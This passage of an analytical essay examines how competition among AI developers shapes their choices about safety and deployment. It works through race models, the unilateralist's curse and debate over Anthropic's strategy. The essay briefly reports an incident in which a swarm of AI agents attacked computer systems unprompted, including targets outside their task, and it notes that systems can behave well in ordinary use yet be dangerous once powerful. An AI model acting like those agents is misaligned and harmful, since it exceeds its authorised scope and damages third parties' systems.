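By the same reasoning, a developer about to deploy should worry if others could deploy something similar and have chosen not to, because it may be the one that has made the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent should judge the step's value assuming that its own estimate is the highest in the group. They calculate the thresholds for a case where *V* is itself uncertain, with an average of zero and the same spread as the errors. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, while each of two agents should require at least 0.54 standard deviations and each of four should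 require at least 1.

Here a larger number of developers is a reason for each to be more careful, which is the opposite of what the stopping rule implies. The results differ because nothing bad happens in the curse if nobody acts, whereas in the stopping example rivals deploy at a steady rate whatever anyone thinks about safety. To decide which advice to follow, a developer has to work out why the others have not deployed. Their restraint is informative if they have looked at the evidence and decided against deploying, but not if they are simply not ready yet, in which case waiting for them is dangerous.

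#### When judgments are correlated

Bostrom and colleagues assume that developers' errors are independent, and the percentages in the table rest on the same assumption. Real developers' errors are probably not independent, because researchers move between companies, read the same papers and run similar tests. A flaw in a common test could mislead all the developers at once.

Adding developers raises the chance that at least one errs by less when their judgments are correlated. If their judgments were perfectly correlated, that chance would stay at 10 percent however many developers there were. If they all shared a single judgment half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance for ten developers would be about 38 percent, compared with 65 percent if they always judged independently.

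Developers' opinions are less useful to one another when their errors are correlated. If each of three developers would wrongly approve an unsafe kind of system 10 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would wrongly approve it only about 3 percent of the time. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the vote would be wrong 10 percent of the time, no better than one developer deciding alone, and no one would dissent when it was wrong.

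#### Ways of lifting the curse

Agents who share a goal can pool their data and reasoning before anyone acts. Pooling is often enough, but the information may be too dangerous to share, and people sometimes still disagree when they have the same facts. Agents can also agree to defer to the group, whatever they privately believe. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the group's bias toward action, though they prefer a majority vote. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until they could agree on guidelines at a conference the following year.

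These remedies need nearly everyone to take part. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the world's climate. Four agree to be bound by a vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead regardless. The others might reasonably refuse to give it a vote, but that would not stop it. The curse also works in reverse when one agent can block something that needs everyone's consent, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. A sincere developer with an unusually low opinion of an agreement to slow down could block it, just as a sincere optimist could deploy too early.

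One objection to conformity is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with the same access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that dissenters' successes may be more memorable than their failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. Neither reply shows that conformity is always best, but the case for it is stronger when the decision is whether to deploy a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe than when it is whether to leak a document.

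Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often keep the curse under control. A researcher who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug does little harm, because many later stages are designed to find side effects. The curse matters most where no such stages exist, and Armstrong names tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), badly regulated areas and new technologies. Tail risks make the curse worse because there is little data, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions, and the most optimistic estimate is then far from the truth. Armstrong thought future AI would combine all these conditions.

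### Cautious developers among incautious ones

Karnofsky divides AI developers into cautious ones, which take the danger of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones, which don't. The "deployment problem" is the question of what a cautious developer should do when it is close to building an extremely powerful system. Karnofsky compares the situation to a race across a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the runners. A cautious developer has to move slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster itself, but not so slowly that incautious developers take the lead.

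The pressure to deploy can arise even if every developer is cautious. Karnofsky imagines two companies that would both love to go slowly. Each worries that the other will deploy first, with less care, and then either endanger the world or, if its system turns out to be safe, win the market. So both race, even though each may be wrong about the other.

The problem could also arise if alignment were fairly easy. Suppose a safe system took only about 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one. Karnofsky would still find this nerve-wracking, because many developers might try to build a system without the extra effort. Some could be well-meaning companies that mistakenly believe they have done enough. Making a system safe enough to sell may take much less work than making it robustly safe. It may also take different work, since a system can behave well in ordinary use and still be dangerous once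 it has enough power.

Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers together will always be able to "contain" the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by preventing those systems from causing a catastrophe. Several of the measures Karnofsky proposes would change a term in the stopping rule:

- **Alignment research** increases *s*, the rate at which the developer's own risk falls.
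- **Demonstrating the danger** could persuade rivals to wait, which lowers *h*. If the research shows that the danger is small, *p* and *q* were both too high to begin with.
- **Sharing safety techniques** lowers *q*.
- **Guarding model weights** keeps thieves from adding to *m*. A merger with a rival would reduce *m* directly.
- **Monitoring by governments** lowers *h*, if they can find dangerous projects and stop them.

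A cautious developer can also deploy its own system defensively, to fix security holes, help with alignment research, and watch for signs of dangerous projects. If safe and powerful systems are already common, a misaligned one might have more trouble making money or gaining allies.

Hurrying makes sense only if deploying first gives the world some protection from other developers. The stopping example assumed that it protects the world from all of them. If it doesn't, going first may increase the total risk. Suppose the developer deploys at a risk of 15 percent and a rival deploys later anyway, at 40 percent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 49 percent, compared with 40 percent if only the rival deploys. The assumption that deployment protects may be the weakest step in the well-intentioned case for speed, because selling a product does not obviously stop a careless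 competitor and may even help one through distillation.

The developer must also judge for itself whether going first is safer than waiting. It knows little about its rivals' systems, and Karnofsky's warning about a bias toward acting first applies to this judgment too.

### Staying ahead in order to slow down later

A cautious developer might try to avoid this choice by getting so far ahead that nobody else can deploy yet. If the three rivals in the earlier example don't have finished systems until 12 months after the developer does, the developer still deploys after about 20 months at 15 percent risk. But the rivals have less than eight months to beat it, so the overall risk falls from 26 percent to 20 percent. With a 24-month lead, the developer deploys when the rivals finish their systems, at 12 percent risk, and none of them has had a chance to deploy first.

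A lead is a real advantage, but gaining it may use up resources that safety work needs. If the developer gains its 12-month lead by moving researchers away from safety, so that its risk falls by 3 percent a month instead of 5, the overall risk is back at 26 percent and the lead has not reduced it. The developer also has to use the lead to slow down when the time comes, and a company that treats every slowdown as a threat to its position will not do that.

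The leading American companies are so close together that they may not have much lead to spend on one another.

#### The race to the top

Anthropic's stated strategy relies more on influencing other companies than on having time to spare. In September, Amodei described it as a "middle way" between building AI too fast and not building it. Not building it, he argued, would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), explains how a careful company is supposed to improve the rest of the industry. The company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its good practices attract staff and customers, so competitors copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He writes that other companies almost always become much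 more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". If the strategy works, it lowers *q*, which lets every careful developer wait longer. But he admits that being at the front accelerates the field, even though it also helps a company push the others to improve. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not leading.

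Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses that admission to argue that if a company can set an example from second place or joint first, setting an example does not justify trying to lead. Mowshowitz also argues that by racing toward superintelligence in order to improve safety standards, Anthropic induces others to join both the race to superintelligence and the race to improve standards. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade because he thinks the standards at Anthropic's "top" are still woefully inadequate. Someone who thought those standards nearly sufficient could accept the rest of the argument and still favor the strategy.

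Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting. It supports the claim that competitors pay attention to what candidates say, but it is weaker evidence that those competitors become safer, since a company can adopt a visible practice to attract staff without changing how long it waits before deployment. It also doesn't show how much faster competitors moved because Anthropic was ahead.

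#### A former employee's objection

The most direct criticism of staying ahead comes from Zarkesh (2026), who used to help Anthropic do it. He joined the company in October 2024 and later led an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, dated November 26 and updated December 1, he explains why he left about three months earlier.

Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, but he objects to what those motives lead to. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead", and it becomes easier to compromise on safety to stay at the frontier. He gradually became disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind.

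Zarkesh sees this in how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Over time it came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as desirable rather than merely acceptable. Zarkesh adds that the company removed a commitment to pause its own capabilities work under certain conditions. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, dates the removal to a February 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy.

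This history fits the stopping rule, in which a developer whose values stay the same accepts more risk as competition grows. It would also fit a company that changed its mind after learning more about the risks, or one that had come to like its own success. We cannot tell which happened from the sequence of events alone.

Zarkesh's more original point is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI and Sam Altman. It justifies much of its speed by saying that it does not trust others to lead, and the more charitably it views them, the harder that speed is to defend. He found similar motivated reasoning in individuals. People who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm, and they are surrounded by intelligent colleagues with the same biases. He did not see the extent of his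 own motivated reasoning until he had left.

In the example, the developer's estimate of *q* now depends partly on what it wants to do. A high *q* justifies speed, so a developer that is already going fast has a reason to keep its estimate high. If Zarkesh is right, the developers with the strongest need to feel that they are doing good may be especially prone to this error. A company that wanted only profit would not have this need to believe that its rivals were dangerous.

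He also argues that Anthropic has made the race worse by pushing the frontier forward, helping Chinese developers through distillation, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He believes its hawkish views of competitors and of China have held back cooperation. Later in the letter, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he adds that a company will struggle to lead others by example once it has alienated them. This is a particular problem for the race to the top, which depends on competitors wanting to copy Anthropic.

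#### Replies and other testimony

Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Faisal, who cites Business Insider. Amodei's November essay answers some of the same criticism, though it is not a reply to the letter. Amodei writes that Anthropic has surely made many mistakes, that its record supports the strategy overall, and that it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zarkesh partly agrees. He gives the company a great deal of credit for bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. Those decisions suggest that Anthropic will sometimes risk its position, though they came late and Zarkesh evidently thinks they are not enough.

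Jacob Coxon also left Anthropic, resigning in September after four months, and said that its staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race", as Fortune (2026) reports. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Coxon was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Four months is a short time in which to see such a compromise, and Zarkesh was there for almost two years. Both are individual accounts by people who had decided to leave, and neither shows how often the company's leaders chose speed over safety, or what they would have done without competitors.

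A pessimistic view of rivals could be correct even if a developer has a motive to believe it. Amodei's September essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including targets unrelated to their task. He thinks it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That suggests the gap between *q* and *p* is smaller than the case for staying ahead requires, at least among the leading American companies. These incidents are weak evidence about developers elsewhere, and Amodei's case against stopping relies heavily on concerns about authoritarian states.

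Zarkesh wants Anthropic to give up the idea that its existence depends on a low opinion of its competitors, though he does not think it has to close or fall behind. He calls for Amodei and Altman to talk to each other directly. He sees an opening in OpenAI's decision in November to publish its models' pretraining losses, which measure how well they predict text and are among the most closely guarded figures in the industry. OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would do the same. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but allows that OpenAI may favor a pacing system based on those figures because it would do well under one. He expects every company's proposals to be partly self-interested, and every system to leave room for judgment calls even with outside evaluators. Each company would have to trust the others to keep to the spirit of the agreement, and he worries that Anthropic's view of its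 rivals will make it especially hard for Anthropic to do so.

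## How the number of competitors changes the level of safety chosen

In the stopping example, the rivals deployed at a steady rate whatever the developer did, but real rivals can respond. If one company cuts its safety work short, the others may do the same. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) works out where this stops in a simple kind of race.

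In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference because only the winner's system runs.

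The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would by going from the bottom of the capability range to the top. If μ is 4, dropping every precaution gains it a quarter as much as crossing that range would.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who succeeds, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

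### Why extra teams reduce safety

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their own staff and resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The *n* teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

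If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, there are two effects:

- **It is more likely to win.** Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Whoever finishes first has a working system with probability *s*, and the team is better off by *e* if that system is its own. The expected gain is therefore ε·*s*·*e*/μ.
- **Its system is more dangerous if it wins.** The team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it now has an extra chance ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

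In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Adding rivals reduces a team's expected loss from cutting precautions but doesn't change its expected gain. The gain stays the same because the team has more rivals to overtake but is less often close to the front, and these two effects cancel out. The loss shrinks because a team suffers from its own missing precautions only when it wins, which is rare when many teams compete.

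Safety does not fall to zero, because winning is worth less when the winning system will probably fail. If the teams started with complete safety and kept cutting it a little in response to one another, they would stop at the equilibrium.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three, 80 percent for five and 90 percent for ten. Most of the risk comes from the first few rivals, since the third team adds 17 percentage points and the tenth adds only about one.

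Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. With *e* = 0.5, two teams take no risk, three have a 33 percent risk and five have a 60 percent risk. Teams stay completely safe as long as *n* is at most μ/*e*, so halving the enmity doubles the number of teams that can compete without taking any risk.

### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak teams can win only by taking risks. A team's chance of winning is now (x/μ)^(n−1), the probability that every other team is weaker. Balancing gain and loss as before gives

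s = x / (e·(n − 1) + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. More rivals make a team of any given capability less careful, unless it is strong enough to choose complete safety anyway. With *e* = 0.5, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.67 against one rival and 0.33 against four.

If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team knows its lead, Δ. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, *s*, so the second team's system would work with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)·*s*. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *e*·*s* is no more than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without being overtaken.

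The number of teams does not appear in this formula, and a rival far behind does not affect the level of safety the leader chooses. More teams increase the danger because they make it more likely that one is close behind the leader. With μ = 1, the average lead is 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five. A lead can also shrink without any new teams, for example when a follower distills the leader's models. If the leader was already cutting corners on safety, its level of safety then falls in proportion to its lead.

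The formulas give these risks of disaster, with the figure for two teams before the one for five:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 4, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50%, 80% | 0%, 60% | 0%, 0% |
| Its own capability | 67%, 83% | 56%, 72% | 4.7%, 4.0% |
| Every team's capability | 67%, 83% | 42%, 67% | 12%, 27% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Today's leading AI companies can compare their released models on public tests, so their situation is probably closest to the last row, though they still hide some of their stronger models. But the teams in this model choose only once and cannot react to a rival's actions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the model therefore leaves out questions about observing and coordinating with rivals over time.

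### When five teams are safer than two

In one exception to the table's general pattern, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. This happens when the teams know only their own capabilities, μ is 4 and *e* is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this case, and that the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. But in the formulas, the capability below which teams take risks is also higher with more competitors, at 3 with five teams and 1.5 with two. As a result, the winner is more likely to have cut corners with five teams (24 percent) than with two (14 percent). However, the best of five teams is usually close to the level at which it would take no risk, so it cuts corners only slightly. When the winner has cut corners, the average risk of disaster is 17 percent with five teams and 33 percent with two.

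This exception requires capability to matter much more than risk-taking. With *e* = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5 percent. The exception also depends on secrecy, since with public information and the same μ and *e*, five teams carry more than twice the risk of two. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging groups to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to ensure that the separated teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

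### Teams that do not mind losing

A developer that only wants to avoid catastrophe should have little enmity toward a rival it trusts. If every team has *e* = 0, nobody gains by winning, so all of them can choose complete safety, and there is no race however many teams there are. (The formula for teams that know only their own capability does not apply here, because its derivation would divide by zero.)

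Even a little enmity can lead teams to cut safety. If two teams each know only their own capability, and μ is 1, an enmity of 0.1 produces a 39 percent risk of disaster. The weakest teams have little to lose by cutting safety, because they seldom win. Slightly stronger teams then cut theirs to stay ahead, and so on up the range of capability.

The model also gives every team the same enmity, so it leaves out the case of a careful developer among careless ones. To add that case, suppose one team does not care who succeeds, but its *m* rivals all choose a fixed, low level of safety *r*. No team knows any team's capability, including its own, and μ is 1. The careful team now has a reason to win, because winning stops a careless team from finishing first.

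If the careful team is safer than its rivals by *d*, it wins with probability (1 − d)^(m+1)/(m + 1), and winning raises the chance of a good outcome by *d*. The product of the two is largest when *d* is 1/(m + 2), so the careful team chooses

s = r + 1/(m + 2)

up to a maximum of 1. If the rivals' safety is 0.2, the careful team chooses 0.53 against one rival, 0.37 against four and 0.29 against nine. It would have chosen 1 if it had trusted them. With one rival, it stays completely safe if the rival's safety is at least two thirds, but with four rivals theirs has to be at least five sixths.

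So more competitors can lead a developer to choose less safety even if it has no enmity toward them but distrusts them, as in the stopping rule. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. Some of these measures might also reduce distrust, but a careful developer also needs its rivals to become safer, or at least evidence that they already are.

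### What the model leaves out

The model does not include time. Each team picks a level of safety, *s*, that reduces its score, whereas a real developer chooses how many months to wait and can change its mind as it learns more. It is reasonable to read a lower *s* as a shorter acceptable delay, but the model gives no way to convert *s* into months.

The model also fixes the number of teams before the race starts, so comparing two teams with five means comparing two separate races. In the loop, the other three teams join because the first two are waiting, and those two may hurry because they expect this. The model therefore supports the claim that a more crowded race is usually less safe, but it does not cover whether waiting makes the race more crowded.

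Its result also depends on the assumption that the first system alone determines the outcome. If several companies' systems will be in use at the same time, a developer has to worry about all of them, and adding competitors can have the opposite effect.

### Why two competitors might be the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a competition in which every player's system is in use. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player loosens them past some unknown point, everyone is destroyed. The danger therefore depends only on the least careful player. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and a number α describes how much the relative strength of their technologies affects who wins.

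A catastrophe is worth −1 to a player, and winning the prize is worth π. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to lose to the Nazis than to take any chance of a nuclear explosion igniting the air or the sea. That attitude corresponds to π = 0. He later decided he could accept a chance of up to about three in a million, and the project went ahead when the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" to put such an exact limit on the risk, since the real question was whether the physicists had the right model.

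A player that is more careful than the rest gives up strength without making anyone safer, because the least careful player still poses the same danger. In equilibrium, all the players therefore loosen their restrictions to the same level, and that level lasts only if none of them wants to loosen its restrictions slightly more.

The harm a developer risks by loosening restrictions further hardly depends on the number of players. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". But the benefit shrinks as players are added, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest against many opponents. The benefit is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. A single developer would take no risk. In Polborn's numerical example, where π is 0.1, α is 3 and the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the probability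 of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with two players, 4.5 percent with five and 2.6 percent with ten.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams are uninformed, adding competitors reduces what a team loses by cutting safety and leaves what it gains unchanged. In the model here, adding competitors reduces the gain and leaves the loss almost unchanged. Going from one developer to two is dangerous in both models, but adding a third strengthens the incentive to cut safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model and weakens it in this one.

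Polborn's result is not very reassuring. It describes the best equilibrium, but any number of players can end up with no restrictions at all. It also assumes that newcomers are no more eager to win than the existing players, and the most eager player determines how much risk everyone takes. If one of the five players had a π of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the probability of catastrophe would be 12 percent, almost twice as high as with the original two.

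The danger is also shared, so another system with the same restrictions adds no new risk. If the risks were independent, two systems with a 6.7 percent risk each would have a 13 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe, while five with a 4.5 percent risk each would have a 21 percent chance. These figures hold the players' choices fixed, though they would probably choose differently if they knew the risks were independent. Gan similarly finds that when every lab brings its own fixed hazard, total risk rises with the number of labs in the cases he calculates. It rises even though extra labs can lead each one to put a smaller share of its computing power into research, despite each demanding more added safety for a month of delay.

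### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present a model in which more competitors make the race more dangerous. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms leads each firm to spend a larger share on speed. For example, two firms with 50 units each might spend half on safety, while ten firms with 10 units each might spend only a fifth. The industry has 100 units either way, but its safety spending falls from 50 to 20. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

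A fixed pool of resources is a reasonable assumption for companies competing for the same limited supply of chips and researchers. It fits less well when the new competitor is a foreign company with its own chips and its own government's money, because that company adds to the pool as well as taking a share of it.

#### Racing when the prize has negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms still race to achieve it.

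An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm values its own safe success at 10, a rival's safe success at 0 and a catastrophe at −20, and whoever builds AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Building AGI is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 to the firm, so it would not build it if it had no rivals. But if a rival builds it first, the firm gains nothing from success and faces the same risk of catastrophe, so the expected value is −0.4 × 20 = −8. A firm that is sure someone will build AGI would therefore rather build it itself. With these values, AGI is not worth building for a firm with no rivals once the risk exceeds one in three, so the critical number of firms is the number at which competition pushes the risk past that point.

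Firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. This could help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Karnofsky's imagined company Magma reasons similarly, but it aims to protect the world rather than win a prize.

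The example relies on the firm's belief that the others will go ahead regardless. If its withdrawal would make them slow down, staying out could be better than racing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a more extreme conclusion, that making the catastrophe worse does nothing to deter players from deploying. The risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when they decide when to deploy. In Polborn's model, a worse catastrophe does deter players, because a player that goes further than the others adds to the risk. Fear of catastrophe therefore slows a developer down only if it thinks its own decision changes the risk.

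#### What the model implies for policy

Mergers can make the race safer by reducing fragmentation. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Extra resources can reduce the risk when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but they increase it when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one. A regulator would have to know which kind of industry it was dealing with, and that depends partly on how dangerous the firms believe AGI is.

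For this reason, Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue safety as well as speed. This would also give a few companies more power over the technology.

The model also predicts that if one firm convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors will slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Rivals would have no reason to respond to a promise that the firm could quietly break. Firms may support industry-wide rules for a similar reason. Bueno de Mesquita notes that AI companies that call for regulation need not be acting only out of public spirit, because common limits relieve each firm of some of the pressure to keep up with the others.

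The least intuitive proposal is to add a competitor: a publicly funded project that puts safety before speed. Such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. It would have to remain cautious even when a private firm was about to overtake it, which might be difficult for a government that also wanted its country to develop AGI first.

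## How much added safety a competing lab demands for one more month

In the race models above, developers choose a level of caution, which is hard to convert into months of delay. Gan measures delay directly in months. He compares the risk removed by waiting one more month with what the lab loses by waiting, and that loss depends on how many other labs are racing.

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to put into research on stronger models. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that puts half of its computing power into research on stronger models gets through the period in 18 months. Halving that share adds only about four months, partly because computing power doubles every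 six months in the model, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each stage.

### What one month of delay removes

The value of a month, V, is the cumulative hazard that the industry avoids if every lab reaches AGI one month later. During that month the labs learn more about safety, but dangerous models also stay in use longer. When three labs race at full speed, the extra knowledge removes 10.8 percent a month and the extra exposure adds 2.6 percent, so V is about 8.3 percent (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding).

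The cumulative hazard of that race is 1.39, which means a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If every lab took one more month, the probability would fall to about 73 percent.

V shrinks as the labs slow down, because there is less danger left to remove in the next month. A lab therefore keeps accepting delay until the next month is worth less than its hurdle.

### Three hurdles

Suppose first that a common rule sets the same research share for every lab. One of them will win the market whenever they reach AGI, so an extra month only delays the win. Gan assumes the labs discount the future at a rate *r* of 0.25 percent a month, about 3 percent a year. Another month is worth taking as long as V is at least *r*.

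Suppose that *N* labs choose separately and that arriving early earns no prize. If one lab waits a month, only its own system becomes safer, and the industry's hazard falls by V/*N*. The lab still bears the full loss from the delay, *r*, so it waits only if V is at least *N·r*. Its wait also protects the other labs, since a catastrophe at any lab would ruin them all, but it doesn't count that benefit. With three labs, V must be at least 0.75 percent a month.

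A prize for speed raises the hurdle much further. Each lab that survives has a business worth *B*, and the one that wins commercial leadership gets an extra Π. The prize share, π, is the prize as a fraction of the whole industry's value:

π = Π / (Π + N·B)

Gan sets Π at three times *B*, so with three labs the prize is half of the total. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. Gan's κ is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other still wins only 55 percent of the time.

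Three level labs each have a one in three chance of the prize. A lab that waits one month more than the others loses about 1.7 percentage points of that chance, which is worth 0.05*B*. It expected to end up with 2*B* (its business plus a third of the prize), so the month costs it 2.5 percent through the prize and 0.25 percent through discounting. Its wait removes only a third of V, and V therefore has to be three times 2.75 percent, or 8.3 percent, before the month is worthwhile. For any number of labs, the lab waits if

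V ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π

| Situation | Hurdle | With three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule | r | 0.25% a month |
| Separate choices, no prize for speed | N·r | 0.75% a month |
| Race for a prize | N·r + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% a month |

A competing lab demands 33 times as much added safety for a month of delay as it would under a common rule.

### What the labs do

| Racing labs | Hurdle | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
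|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% a month | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each added lab raises *N·r* by a quarter of a point and gives every lab one more rival to take the prize from. It also brings its own business, so the prize is a smaller share of the industry's value (60 percent with two labs, 43 percent with four), but this only partly offsets the first effect. Adding a third lab shortens the takeoff period by almost ten months. With four labs, each one already puts everything except its safety share into research and nothing into serving customers, so a fifth lab can't make them go faster.

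Under a common rule, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the risk of catastrophe is 6 percent, with labs using only 0.06 percent of their computing power for research. Research still continues because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold over those months, so by the end 0.06 percent of it is more than a lab's entire supply at the start. If the rule could postpone arrival by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47 percent.

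Without a prize for speed, three labs that choose separately take 55 months and run a 12 percent risk. Removing the prize therefore closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but its share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. If the labs first learned to count the harm they might do to one another, and still raced for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 percent. Removing the prize after that would close only another 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the benefit of waiting triples the weight of every reason to hurry. Gan averages the results from the two orders and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the prize.

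### When one lab slows down alone

If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent while its rivals remain free to choose their own levels, the rivals cut theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

Most of this improvement comes from the careful lab's own system. If its rivals had ignored it, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent. But the lab arrives about four years after the others and has roughly a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. Its rivals respond so little because each still has one serious competitor, so their hurdle falls only to about 7.5 percent. Less drastic restraint is no more effective as an example to rivals. A lab that goes down to 10 percent research achieves 30 percent of what a common rule at 10 percent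 would.

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may even speed up. Gan finds that they slow down too only if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2). With three labs, the prize has to be worth more than three times a lab's basic business, and with four labs, more than eight times. Leading by example is therefore less likely to work when there are more labs, at least if they are otherwise identical and want the same prize.

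A voluntary promise by all three labs to use the common share would not last either. At that pace, one more month adds only 0.25 percent in safety, far below the minimum a racing lab demands, so each lab would gain by breaking the promise. An agreement that doesn't restrict speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, doesn't change that minimum.

### A lower risk of catastrophe

Many people would find a 75 percent risk implausible, so Gan also works through a case in which a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk. He adjusts κ to keep the racing labs at 50 percent research.

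| | 75 percent case | 25 percent case |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
| Takeoff period when racing | 18 months | 18 months |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | 48 months |
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
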